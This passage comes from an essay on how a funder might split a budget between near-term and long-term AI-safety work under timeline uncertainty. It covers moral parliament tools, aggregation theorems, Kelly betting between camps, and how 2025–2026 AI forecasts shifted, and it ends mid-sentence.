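A loan between camps requires the lender to trust the borrower for years, whereas a compromise can be carried out all at once. If the early camp borrows, by 2032 it may believe that AI will arrive in 2034 and that it needs every dollar. Rethink Priorities describes a similar case in which people focused on global catastrophes lose a bet to people focused on global health, then discover a new pandemic threat that seems more important than keeping their promise. The early camp may also have lost its donors, since the failed forecast that triggers repayment could drive them away.

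Requiring collateral defeats the purpose of a loan meant to let the early camp spend more now. If the camp had to set aside $30 million to borrow $20 million, it would have $10 million less to spend now.

A lender can end up worse off even if the borrower repays in full. If the borrower uses the money to build a successful field, the funder may become more confident in the borrower's worldview and give the lender a smaller share of future budgets. The loan agreement could prevent this by fixing the lender's future share, but then the funder would have to ignore some of what it learned.

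Rethink Priorities points out that a single large funder can enforce these deals much more easily than a group of small donors. The example fund could write the repayment into its budget rules and name an outside judge to decide whether transformative AI had arrived. Separate donors have weaker tools, such as reputation. In a movement with a common cause, a camp that broke its promises could lose the others' cooperation.

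A bargain also needs someone on each side who can refuse it. If the fund's director moves $20 million from slow work to fast work and calls it a loan, without asking anyone who speaks for the late camp, she has made an ordinary allocation decision and should judge it by the good she expects it to do.

### When averaging overrules everyone

Anna and Carla could try to avoid bargaining by averaging their probabilities and, separately, their values. This can lead to a plan that both think is worse.

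Suppose they are choosing between two campaigns for a law that would give a government agency control of advanced AI. Under plan A, the agency's powers would expire at the end of 2031, so it would control AI only if AI arrived early. Under plan B, the powers would begin in 2032, so it would control AI only if AI arrived late. Anna wants the agency to have control, but Carla fears it would abuse its power.

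| | Chance of early arrival | Value of agency control | Value of no agency control | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 75% | 12 | 0 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Carla | 5% | 0 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Averages | 40% | 6 | 5 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

Anna and Carla both strongly prefer plan A, but a fund that averages their probabilities and values would choose plan B. Taking the geometric mean of their odds instead gives a 28% chance of early arrival, which makes plan B look even better.

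A more sophisticated average can't solve the problem in general. The *Pareto principle* holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, considered groups that combine their members' beliefs and values separately, keep any belief that all members share, and then maximise expected utility. They proved that such a group can always satisfy the Pareto principle only if it takes its beliefs from a single member. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes a related theorem he had proved earlier. Under some technical conditions, a group that maximises expected utility and follows any strict preference shared by all its members must adopt one member's probabilities or one member's values. No rule can satisfy a stronger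 version of the principle, which also requires the group to be indifferent whenever all its members are, and to prefer any option that at least one member prefers and nobody thinks worse.

*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) uses a much weaker unanimity condition but also requires the group to update its preferences correctly on new evidence. If small changes in people's views must also never cause sudden jumps in the group's preferences, the only rules that meet these requirements average people's values arithmetically and their beliefs geometrically.

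These results aren't a problem for a fund whose members have the same values. The difference in expected value between two plans is linear in the probability of early arrival, so if Anna and Carla shared values and both preferred plan A, plan A would also be better at every probability between 5% and 75%, including any average of their forecasts.

### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

The fund doesn't have to choose plan A just because Anna and Carla both want it. Anna supports it because she expects AI to arrive while the agency has power, and Carla because she expects it to arrive after that power has expired. If they agreed on any probability other than 50%, one of them would switch to plan B. Mongin calls a shared preference held for conflicting reasons *spurious unanimity*.

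In an example from Philippe Mongin, the people of a small, poor country all want a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some welcome it because they think it will sweep away their traditional way of life. The others value that way of life and think the bridge will bring only a little extra convenience. Mongin argues that an international organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to build the bridge, because the two groups' reasons conflict and the agreement doesn't settle which reasons the organisation should accept. His obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, mentions two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

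The loan between timeline camps can have the same weakness. Camps that are certain of their dates would sign it whatever the true chance of early arrival, since the borrower is sure it won't have to repay and the lender is sure it will be repaid. If the fund would have moved the $30 million to slow work in 2032 anyway, the loan does good overall only when the chance of early arrival is above one-third. A donor asked to approve the loan should therefore work out its expected value with her own credence, and not rely on both camps' approval.

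Mongin suggests following unanimous preferences only when people agree about both probabilities and values. That avoids the impossibility theorem, but he shows that even people who agree about probabilities can all be wrong if they haven't shared their evidence. Suppose two people each secretly draw a ball from an urn of black balls with very few white ones, then replace it, and both draw white. Each assumes the other probably drew black, so both say that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Someone who hears both answers can work out that both people drew white, so the number is two, which is even. The two people would work this out too if they told each other their answers.

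Anna and Carla should therefore compare their evidence before they bargain. If they have the same values and no money of their own, they should then pool their forecasts, because by bargaining they would ignore leverage that they both accept. With constant returns, they don't need to agree on exact weights, only on whether Anna's forecast should get more or less than about 40% of the weight. Fast work has the higher expected value if it should get more, and slow work does if it should get less.

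Pooling credences is harder if Carla controls $60 million herself. At equal weights the pooled credence is 40%, which would put her money into fast work. She estimates that fast work does only about a tenth as much good per dollar as slow work, so she has no reason to agree unless Anna's evidence changes her mind. A compromise or a loan may be the best Anna can get.

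## Using a moral parliament tool for risk allocation

A compromise or a loan requires two parties who can each refuse. A fund with one board and one budget can instead imagine its timeline camps as delegates to a *moral parliament*. The fund gives each camp seats in proportion to its credence in that camp's view, then adopts the budget the delegates would vote for or agree on. Philosophers designed this procedure for people who are uncertain between moral theories, so a fund that uses it for arrival dates has to decide what its delegates represent.

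### From Bostrom's metaphor to a voting rule

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) traces the moral parliament to a 2006 suggestion by Nick Bostrom. Bostrom published a short version in a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, where he called the parliament a metaphor that seemed roughly right. Each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain for each other's support before they vote. Someone who is 90% confident in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism would live mostly for herself, but she might donate part of her income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would give up their influence on everything else to get that.

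Under ordinary majority rule, a majority of egoist delegates could ignore the rest. Bostrom and Ord's solution is to make the delegates falsely believe that an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning, which gives even a large majority a reason to make deals. In reality, the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord call the system that the delegates believe in *proportional chances voting*.

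Suppose the example fund's early camp has 40 delegates and its late camp has 60. In the earlier two-round example, fast work is three times as good as usual in the first $50 million round, and slow work is three times as good as usual in the second. Under majority rule, the late camp wins both rounds and gets 200 units by its own standards, while the early camp gets nothing. If the late camp believes in the lottery, it expects only 120 units from voting for slow work both times. It will therefore agree to back fast work in the first round in return for the early camp's votes for slow work in the second. This trade gives the late camp 150 units and the early camp 300.

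With a single round and constant returns, the camps have nothing to trade, so each votes for its own favourite. The late camp wins with 60 votes, and the whole $100 million goes to slow work. The pretended lottery also works only when the delegates are imaginary. Newberry and Ord admit that members of a real parliament would eventually notice the trick, so a fund that used its own staff as delegates would have to hold a real lottery or guarantee each camp a share.

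Voting can also produce a cycle. In Newberry and Ord's example, three theories each have a third of the delegates, and majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can't happen when the fund only divides money between fast and slow work, because each delegate has a favourite split and likes other splits less the further they are from it. It could happen if the fund divided its money among AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk.

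### How Rethink Priorities' tool works

*Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool* (Shiller, July 2024) announced an online moral parliament that anyone can use to divide a charitable budget. The user first chooses some worldviews. Rethink Priorities scores each one from 0 to 1 on how much it values different kinds of creatures, present and future individuals, preventing harm and creating benefits, and goods such as pleasure or justice. Each worldview also has an attitude to risk. The Kantian worldview, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to animals, and is strongly risk-averse.

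The user then chooses from 19 invented projects. A project's *scale* is how much good it would do if it succeeded and all its effects counted fully. Its *risk profile* gives the chances that it will fail, backfire or do much better than expected. Each project also has figures for who benefits and how.

Suppose a project has a scale of 100, with 90% of its benefits going to humans and 10% to birds and mammals. Under a worldview in which humans count for 1 and these animals for 0.5, the scale is multiplied by 0.95. If only a fifth of the benefits go to people alive today and no one else counts, it is multiplied again by 0.2, giving a score of 19 before any adjustment for risk.

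Finally, the user gives each worldview a number of delegates and picks a method for reaching a decision. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* explains the main ones:

- *My Favourite Theory* follows the worldview with the most delegates.
- *Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness* multiplies each worldview's score for a budget by its share of the seats, adds up the results and picks the budget with the highest total.
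- *Maximin* picks the budget whose lowest score from any worldview is highest.
- In approval voting, delegates approve every budget that gives them at least 80% of what they would get from their favourite one. The user can change this threshold.
- In ranked-choice and Borda voting, delegates rank single projects, and the winner gets all the money.
- *Moral Marketplace* gives each worldview a share of the budget to spend as it likes.
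- Nash bargaining starts from the same shares and looks for deals that every worldview prefers. Rethink Priorities says such deals are fairly rare in the tool.

By default, the tool assumes square-root returns, which encourage most of these methods to spread money around. Users can change that too.

A later version of the tool lets users replace the worldviews, projects and moral questions by editing a spreadsheet. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Distributing Movement Building Resources* applies this version to the question of how effective altruists should build their movement. The "Mass Movement" delegates favor having many members who work on a range of causes, while the "AI Elites" favor a smaller, more committed group that works mainly on AI safety. These worldviews are partly beliefs about strategy, so a user could easily add "Early Arrival" and "Late Arrival" delegates.

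### Putting the timeline in the projects

The example fund could have every delegate use the same timeline probabilities. Fast work would get twice the scale of slow work, and their risk profiles would show a 60% chance of achieving nothing for fast work and 40% for slow work. A risk-neutral delegate would then value fast work at the usual 0.8 units per million dollars and slow work at 0.6.

This fits the purpose of the scale setting, which Rethink Priorities uses to keep factual claims about a project the same for all worldviews. In its parliament for farmed animals, it handles doubt about whether insects are sentient in a similar way. In its example, a 35% chance that they are sentient adds a 65% chance that an insect-welfare project does no good. Delegates can still disagree about how much a sentient insect matters.

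If all the example fund's delegates are risk-neutral and share its values, the number of seats each camp has makes no difference. With constant returns, every method except approval voting puts the whole $100 million into fast work. Under approval voting, every delegate approves any budget with at least $20 million of fast work, so the tool's tie-breaking rule would determine the split. With square-root returns, the methods that can divide a budget give 64/36, again except for approval voting.

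The tool scores each project separately, so it would handle risk-averse delegates poorly. As with grants scored in separate buckets, this hides the benefit of combining fast and slow work. With r(p) = p², everything would go to slow work instead of the better 33/67 split.

### Putting the timeline in the delegates

The fund could instead seat 40 delegates who are certain AI will arrive early and 60 who are certain it will arrive late. Early delegates score a million dollars of fast work at 2 and slow work at 0. Late delegates score fast work at 0 and slow work at 1.

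| Method | Fast/slow split, constant returns | Fast/slow split, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, ranked choice or Borda | 0/100 | 0/100 |
| My Favourite Theory | 0/100 | 0/100 |
| Approval voting, 80% threshold | At most $20 million for fast work | At most $36 million for fast work |
| Maximin | 33/67 | 20/80 |
| Moral Marketplace | 40/60 | 40/60 |
| Nash bargaining from those shares | 40/60 | 40/60 |
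| Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness | 100/0 | 64/36 |

Only the last method gives the expected-value split, because it uses the seats as probabilities. The early camp needs 51 seats to win a majority vote but only 34 under this method, since fast work has twice the leverage. Most of the other methods ignore leverage, and maximin again counts it against fast work.

The result of approval voting depends heavily on the threshold. With square-root returns and an 80% threshold, no budget satisfies both camps, so the late camp's approvals decide the outcome. At 70%, everyone approves of budgets that give fast work between $49 million and $51 million, and one of those wins. A board member who wanted more fast work could get it by arguing for a slightly lower threshold.

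Seats can also represent forecasters who aren't certain of a date. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each get a third of the seats and put the chance of early arrival at 75%, 40% and 5%. Their average is still 40%. With constant returns, fast work now wins the majority vote because Anna and Ben both prefer it, and it gets $67 million instead of $40 million under Moral Marketplace. It still gets everything under Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness. So a fund that uses voting or shares could reverse its decision just by replacing delegates who are certain with delegates who have doubts.

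A fund whose members share values should account for timeline uncertainty in its project estimates. Delegates are more useful for representing disagreements about values, like the one between the two advisers who both put early arrival at 40% but disagreed about whether future people count. Rethink Priorities adds that bargaining describes organisations more literally than individuals, because departments can control money, unlike a person's beliefs. A fund whose members disagree about timelines might therefore use delegates to predict what the members would agree to, even if it wouldn't let the delegates set the budget.

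### How much the choice of method matters

Rethink Priorities tested its original tool on a parliament meant to resemble the effective altruism community. About 67% of effective altruists in a 2019 survey identified most with utilitarianism, so about two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. The delegates had to divide money among nine projects in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risk.

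My Favourite Theory strongly favoured the catastrophic-risk projects. Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness divided the money between AI and shrimp welfare, and ranked-choice voting gave everything to shrimp welfare. Approval voting, Moral Marketplace and Nash bargaining spread money across all three areas. Rethink Priorities concluded that no portfolio was clearly best and that people who are unsure about morality also have to worry about which method to use.

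Rethink Priorities found that factual assumptions mattered at least as much as moral ones for this community. When it multiplied the scale of the Cassandra Fund, a project that campaigns for laws against existential threats, by ten, the project became a favourite under Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting. A more valuable future did not sway delegates who cared only about people alive now.

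In a question-and-answer session in August 2024, a member of the team behind the tool (Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues) said they were struck by how much the methods differed, and thought the choice between them depended on "what kind of community we want to be". That is a sensible way for a group to choose its decision rules, but it doesn't help the example fund find out which budget would do the most good.

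Rethink Priorities (2026) launched its Cross-Cause Fund in May to allocate real donations. The fund takes a weighted average of the allocations from nine methods, using 14 worldviews. If the example fund gave equal weight to majority voting, Moral Marketplace and Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness, fast work would get about $47 million with constant returns. This moderate-looking figure depends on which methods the fund includes, and adding My Favourite Theory would lower it to $35 million.

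### Mistakes that can change the answer

A fund can easily count its timeline probabilities twice. Suppose it gives fast work a 40% chance of success and also gives the early camp only 40 of the 100 seats. The early delegates then score fast work at 0.8 instead of 2, and the late delegates score slow work at 0.6 instead of 1. Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness multiplies these scores by the seat shares, which gives 0.32 for fast work and 0.36 for slow work. With constant returns, the whole budget moves to slow work, as it would for the risk-averse delegates, even though no delegate in this example is risk-averse. In its animal parliament, Rethink Priorities avoided double counting by leaving the probability of sentience out of the moral weights, because the risk profiles already included it.

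Splitting one view into several can also change the result. Newberry and Ord imagine someone who has 90% confidence in utilitarianism, split equally among ten versions of it. If she gives the other 10% to egoism, then under My Favourite Theory she should be an egoist. Similarly, if the example fund divides its late camp into three groups of 20, who expect AI in the 2030s, the 2040s and later, the early camp becomes the largest group and gets the whole budget. Newberry and Ord point out that such splitting doesn't matter when delegates vote individually and want the same thing. But if each late group preferred a slightly different kind of slow work, they would split their votes and fast work would win an ordinary vote too.

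Many of Rethink Priorities' demonstrations give every worldview the same number of delegates. If the example fund did that with its early camp and three late groups, the late groups would have 75% of the seats. With constant returns, even Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness would then put everything into slow work (0.75 against 0.5). The fund should decide how many seats to give the late views in total before dividing those seats among the groups.

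A fund can also go wrong by copying a template that leaves out leverage. The projects in the movement-building parliament are assumed to have similar scales, and Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* makes the same assumption about its public-health projects to focus on moral differences. If the example fund gave fast and slow work equal scales, it would ignore the 2-to-1 difference in leverage and put everything into slow work.

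### An allocation that restates its inputs

Treating the tool's output as new evidence is a mistake that is easy to miss. Rethink Priorities used the customisable version to divide money among four global health charities. It took most of its figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell, but used an outside estimate for Heifer International, which gives farm animals to poor families. Rethink Priorities reported that when every delegate in the parliament had GiveWell's moral weights, Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness gave Heifer about 18% of the money.

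Anyone can calculate that figure from the charities' scores without the tool, because with square-root returns, the best budget gives each charity a share proportional to the square of its score.

| Charity | Score | Share of budget from squared scores |
|---|---|---|
| MiracleFeet, which treats club foot | 1,299 | 44% |
| Seasonal malaria prevention | 1,106 | 32% |
| Heifer International | 826 | 18% |
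| Contraception | 454 | 5% |

Heifer's 18% therefore comes from its score and the assumption about returns. With constant returns it would get nothing, because MiracleFeet has a higher score, and with logarithmic returns it would get about 22%. Since every delegate in this parliament has the same moral weights, the deliberation adds nothing. Rethink Priorities then added an equal number of delegates who care about farmed animals and reported that Heifer got less. The same arithmetic gives Heifer about 11%. This drop reflects a moral disagreement, but its size still depends on the scores.

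Likewise, if the board finds the example fund's 64/36 split surprising, it should question the leverage estimate or the returns curve.

### What the makers warn about

Rethink Priorities calls the customised parliaments a proof of concept. It doesn't endorse the results of the movement-building version, because it lacked reliable data on how well the projects work. The team spent many hours discussing the numbers even for the original tool's invented projects, and found it hard to agree. Rethink Priorities also doubts that some moral views fit the tool, since people who think mainly about what is permitted may not assign amounts of value to projects. In a later funding proposal, it said the tool's complexity could make it hard for donors to use, and that some donors may not know what credence to give each worldview.

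The tool also can't model deals that play out over time, so the example fund would have to work out by hand the terms of a loan between its timeline camps.

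## Revising the shares as evidence arrives

Every split so far has used the example fund's credence on a single day. Averaging and fixed buckets differ most when that credence changes. The fund should update its credence as evidence arrives, and this can change the split under averaging but not under fixed buckets.

*Bayes's rule* updates the probability of a claim by multiplying its odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose researchers are about to test whether an AI system can run a three-month research project without human help. The fund thinks a pass is 90% likely if transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2031 and 30% likely if it won't, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3. The fund's odds of arrival by that date start at 2 to 3 (40%), and a pass raises them to 2 to 1 (67%). A fail has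 a likelihood ratio of 1/7 (10% against 70%), so it lowers the probability to about 9%.

| | Before the test | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in early arrival | 40% | 67% | 9% |
| Fast work's expected-value share, constant returns | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Fast work's expected-value share, logarithmic returns | 57% | 80% | 16% |
| Fast work's share with a fixed bucket | 40% | 40% | 40% |
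| Fast work's share with a bucket resized to match credence | 40% | 67% | 9% |

With logarithmic returns, the fixed bucket wastes the equivalent of $6 million before the test and $28 million after a pass. Resizing the bucket to 67% would cut that loss to about $4 million, even though the fund would still be ignoring leverage. A fund that prefers buckets can therefore avoid most of the loss by resizing them.

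### Camps that bet their budgets

Timeline camps that control their own money can resize their buckets by betting against each other. A bet on the arrival date would pay the early camp too late to be useful, but the camps could bet on the research test, which will end long before 2031.

Suppose the early camp has $40 million and puts the chance of a pass at 90%, while the late camp has $60 million and puts it at 30%. Both follow the *Kelly rule*, a betting strategy that maximises the long-run growth of a bettor's money. Under it, a bettor stakes a larger share of their wealth the further their probability is from the one implied by the odds. The two camps' stakes balance at odds that imply a 54% chance of a pass (40% of 90% plus 60% of 30%). At those odds, the early camp stakes about $31 million on a pass and the late camp about $27 million on a fail. After a pass, the early camp has $67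 million and the late camp $33 million. After a fail, they have $9 million and $91 million.

These are the shares that Bayes's rule gave. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proved that the match holds for any number of Kelly bettors. In one of its simulations, 100 bettors started with equal amounts of money and random, fixed beliefs about how often an event would happen. After it had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the bettors whose beliefs were close to two-thirds held the most money. This gave them more influence on the market's price, so the price moved even though nobody had changed their mind.

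Betting also discourages exaggeration. If the early camp thought a pass was 90% likely but bet as though it were 99% likely, it would end up with about $2 million more after a pass, but less than $1 million in total after a fail. If its share depended only on how confident it claimed to be, it would have no such reason to be honest.

The bets still ignore leverage, so a pass leads to a 67/33 split rather than the expected-value split of 80/20. They also suit only some camps. The Kelly rule maximises the expected logarithm of a bettor's money, which makes sense for a camp with logarithmic returns. A camp with constant returns would want to stake everything on any favourable bet, and could lose its whole budget on one test.

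A camp that starts with a very small share of the budget can take a long time to gain influence, even if it is right. A camp that starts with 1% would need five results as favourable as a pass to control more than half the money. So the fund should be careful about giving a view a token share and relying on later evidence to correct it.

### Critch's theorem

Economists have long known that if several people share the same beliefs but want different things, an efficient plan gives each person's interests a fixed weight. Here "efficient" means that no other plan would be better for one person without being worse for another. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed that fixed weights can be inefficient when people's beliefs differ. For two parties, an efficient plan has to choose whatever maximises

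w₁ × P₁(evidence) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(evidence) × E₂[U₂]

Here w₁ is the first party's starting weight, P₁(evidence) is the probability it gave to what has since happened, and E₁[U₁] is how well it now expects to do by its own standards. The party that gave the evidence a higher probability gains weight. If the camps' starting weights produce a 40/60 split with logarithmic returns, after a pass the weights are in the ratio 0.4 × 0.9 to 0.6 × 0.3, which again gives a 67/33 split.

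*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the theorem with a cake. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20, but if they agree that Alice gets all of it if it is red and Bob gets all of it if it is green, each expects 27. A plan with fixed weights can't do this well for both, because it ignores the colour.

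But Alice and Bob can't both be right about the colour. Someone who thought red and green equally likely would expect each of them to get only 15 from the bet, so she would tell them to split the cake. The theorem shows only what people with different beliefs would agree to, which can differ from what a donor with her own beliefs should want for them. The same caution applies to loans between camps.

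The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob had seen evidence that Alice hadn't, she might do better to give up some weight in exchange for it. The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights either, since a plan that gives everything to one party is also efficient. And the parties have to keep the agreement after one of them has lost the bet. The late camp might accept the bet in January and then refuse to hand over $27 million in June. The example fund could prevent this by moving the money itself.

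If everyone at the fund has the same values, the fund can justify moving money after a pass without the theorem, because it has learned that fast work is more likely to be useful. The theorem matters more when the camps also disagree about what is valuable. A camp can then gain influence for its values because it predicted AI progress well, which is acceptable only if the camps actually agreed to the bet.

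### What fixed yearly budgets imply

In a 2023 post, *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere criticised funders who give each cause the same amount every year. He measured the good done by one cause in greens and by the other in reds. Suppose all grants cost the same. In the first year, a fund chooses a grant worth 10 greens over one worth 2 reds, and a grant worth 3 reds over one worth 5 greens. These choices make sense only if a green is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 reds.

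The next year is bad for green and good for red. With its budgets fixed, the fund might pay for a grant worth 4 greens and turn down one worth 4 reds, so it now treats a green as worth at least one red. If it had given up the 3 reds to get the 5 greens in the first year, and the 4 greens to get the 4 reds in the second, it would have gained one green and one red overall. Timeline camps get the same kind of gain by taking turns to pay for unusually good opportunities.

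Fixed shares can also imply strange beliefs about timelines. With logarithmic returns and a 2 to 1 leverage advantage for fast work, spending 40% on fast work and 60% on slow work is best if the chance of early arrival is 25%. If the best fast projects ran out and the two kinds of work had equal leverage, that split would be best only if the chance of early arrival were 40%. A fund that kept the split would be acting as though early arrival had become more likely, even though the only change was that fast work had become less useful.

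Sempere considered letting the causes trade, but he disliked exchange rates that depend on who negotiates best. He preferred to estimate the relative value of grants in different areas. A commenter saw nothing wrong with negotiated rates, since people with different values have no shared scale of value. That defence is weaker for camps that share values but disagree about timelines, because they do have a shared scale.

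The same commenter pointed out that the problem isn't specific to worldviews. A funder with one cause and a constant yearly budget also overpays in bad years and misses good grants in good ones. Each bucket could fix this by saving money in bad years for good ones, without making deals with other buckets. But saving is risky for fast work, because money left over when AI arrives is useless.

Another problem with borrowing between buckets is that the loans may never be repaid. The commenter imagined concern about AI risk growing every year, so that the AI-risk bucket keeps borrowing from an animal-welfare bucket, with repayment promised for when the concern subsides. The animal-welfare bucket exists partly to protect its money in case the view behind the AI-risk bucket is badly wrong, so that view shouldn't determine how urgent the need is. The commenter suggested that the people running the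 AI-risk bucket could make concrete predictions about what would raise or lower their concern, but thought this would take a lot of new work.

Better estimates also cost money. Sempere thought Open Philanthropy could get them for less than $10 million, which is little for a foundation with tens of billions. But if returns are logarithmic, the example fund's 40/60 buckets waste only about $6 million before the test, so the fund couldn't justify spending $10 million to fix them.

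### The case for smoothing

Another commenter objected that if animal-welfare funding went from $100 million to $20 million and then to $300 million, organisations in the field would struggle to survive. Sempere agreed, and suggested rebalancing every few years or treating committed and uncommitted money differently. He saw this as a problem of implementation, not a reason for fixed budgets in principle.

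Open Philanthropy had given similar reasons for *smoothing*, or making large budget changes gradually. Its specialist staff could plan better with stable budgets. They also knew far more about their own grants than about other causes, so comparing every grant across the organisation was impractical. Open Philanthropy also wanted to stay in each cause long enough to have an effect and judge the results fairly. If the best budget for a cause differed from the current one, it might take several years to make the change, especially if that meant cutting the budget.

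The example fund can estimate what this patience would cost. Suppose it spends $100 million every year, returns start afresh each year, and its split is 57/43 when an AI system passes the research test. If it ignores the result, it wastes about $11 million over the next year. If it moves halfway to the new 80/20 split, it wastes only about $3 million that year, and moving half the remaining distance a year later reduces the annual waste to about $1 million. Those losses may well be smaller than the harm from suddenly closing a biosecurity programme.

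Smoothing is harder to justify when the evidence favours early arrival, because a fund that takes five years to build up its fast programme may finish after AI has arrived. The fund could instead use uncommitted money to expand fast work quickly and wind down slow work at the pace its contracts allow, as long as it has reserves to cover the overlap.

### How forecasts moved in 2025 and 2026

Real forecasts have moved both earlier and later. The table shows median forecasts by Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project for when AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

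| When he gave the forecast | Median | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2031 | Two versions of the group's model predicted superhuman coding AI by 2027 or 2028 |
| July 2025 | 2033 | The group corrected its model, and new evidence suggested that AI was slowing some programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | AI was getting better at programming faster than he had expected |

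In April 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo also brought forward their dates for full automation of coding, with Lifland's moving from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project gave several reasons. New AI systems had continued a fast trend in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, and the group now thought this length was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, was also earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. In August, the group moved its dates slightly earlier again.

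Other people's views changed in a similar way for part of this period. According to Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, the view that advanced AI would arrive soon spread widely through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. By the end of the year, people's forecasts were even later than before those models came out. He wondered whether the cause was mood, confusion or a series of surprising research results.

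Metaculus users moved their date for "weakly general AI" later. Some movement of this kind is normal. When a year passes and AI hasn't arrived, the earliest dates drop out of everyone's forecast, so the median moves later even if nothing else has changed.

A fund that followed every movement would have done a lot of work and ended up roughly where it started. Suppose the example fund's credence in early arrival had fallen from 40% to 30% during 2025 and returned to 40% in 2026. With constant returns, the whole $100 million would have moved from fast work to slow work and back. With logarithmic returns, fast work's share would have fallen from 57% to 46% and then returned to 57%.

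### Telling evidence from noise

News is evidence about timelines only if one camp expected it more than the other. If the early camp gave a 95% chance that the next AI model would set a record on some test, and the late camp gave 90%, then a record should raise the fund's credence in early arrival only from 40% to 41%. The absence of news can matter more. Suppose the fund's 40% credence is spread evenly over the five years from 2027 to 2031. If advanced AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, the credence falls to 35%, and if it still hasn't arrived a year later, to 29%. With constant returns, the fund would then move everything to slow work, unless it had found other evidence for early arrival or revised its leverage estimates.

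Opinions can also be evidence. In April, AI Futures Project gave a little weight to the views of company researchers who expected AI to automate AI research very soon. If nobody at the companies had expected AI to take over programming by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some did was at least some evidence for it.

The fund should avoid counting the same news several times, just as it should when forecasters share evidence. If one discovery doubles the odds of early arrival, the fund's credence rises from 40% to 57%. Counting that discovery three times, as a test result, a faster trend and a famous forecaster's earlier date, would raise the credence to 84%.

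Some changes in forecasts aren't responses to new evidence at all:

- *A change of method.* The August forecasts used new inputs, such as company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. They also all assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, whereas only some of the group's forecasters had assumed this before.
- *A change in what people are comparing.* AI Futures Project distinguishes the output of its models from its members' overall forecasts. In April 2025, a model's median for superhuman coding AI was December 2028, while Lifland's own median was 2030. Anyone who compared the model's date with his later forecasts would have exaggerated how much he had changed his mind.
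- *Second thoughts.* A forecaster commenting on AI Futures Project's April update described their own timelines, then looked at the numbers more closely and withdrew the description. They admitted that their views weren't very stable.
- *Bad reporting.* In January, AI Futures Project complained that news articles about its revised forecasts contained substantial errors.

The fund could separate the effect of a new method from that of new evidence by asking forecasters to run the old method on the new data. It can also ask them to write down predictions in advance. AI Futures Project, for example, compares the pace of events with its *AI 2027* scenario. In April it put the pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and in August at 70–90%. But these figures aren't fully comparable, because *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* dropped some old predictions and changed how it counted others.

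The fund can use Bayes's rule to check its record. Before the research test, its credence in early AI has a 54% chance of rising to 67% and a 46% chance of falling to 9%, which averages to its current 40%. If the fund could predict that its credence would be higher next year, it should already have raised it. The rule also limits how much the credence should swing on average. If the fund squares every change from now until it learns whether AI arrived early, the squares should add up to an average of 0.24 (0.4 × 0.6). Six swings of 20 percentage points would reach that total. A fund whose credence had swung that much and was still at 40% would probably have been overreacting.

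The fund may not become more certain each year about when advanced AI will arrive. AI Futures Project told a reader who asked about this that a year of new data should reduce uncertainty on average, but that uncertainty could easily grow, particularly if timelines seemed to be getting longer.

### Continuous updating, reviews and triggers

If moving money cost nothing, the fund would do best to adjust its split whenever its credence changed. In practice, small adjustments usually aren't worth making. The table shows what a fund with logarithmic returns would waste by keeping its 57/43 split for a year after its credence moved away from 40%.

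| New credence in early arrival | Best share for fast work | Waste from keeping 57/43 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 62% | $0.5 million |
| 50% | 67% | $2 million |
| 67% | 80% | $11 million |
| 9% | 16% | $30 million |

If the fund doesn't revise its shares, it wastes roughly four times as much after a ten-point change in credence as after a five-point change. It can therefore ignore small changes with little waste, but it needs to act on large ones. If returns are constant, it should watch most closely for changes that take its credence across the one-third threshold.

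Scheduled reviews save staff time and let grantees know when their funding might change, but they can be late. AI Futures Project planned to update its forecasts every quarter, but other work delayed its second update of 2026 until August. Even on schedule, a yearly review could come eleven months after a major result, which is a long time if advanced AI might arrive within five years.

A *trigger* is an event that the fund agrees in advance will change its budget. Open Philanthropy once sketched a deal between two worldviews in which work on the long-term future would get more money if the risk of civilisation's permanent collapse rose above one level, and work with nearer-term benefits would get more if the risk fell below another. Triggers make it harder for a camp to interpret every result in its own favour, but the fund may choose poor triggers or fail to foresee the most important evidence.

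The example fund could combine reviews with a trigger:

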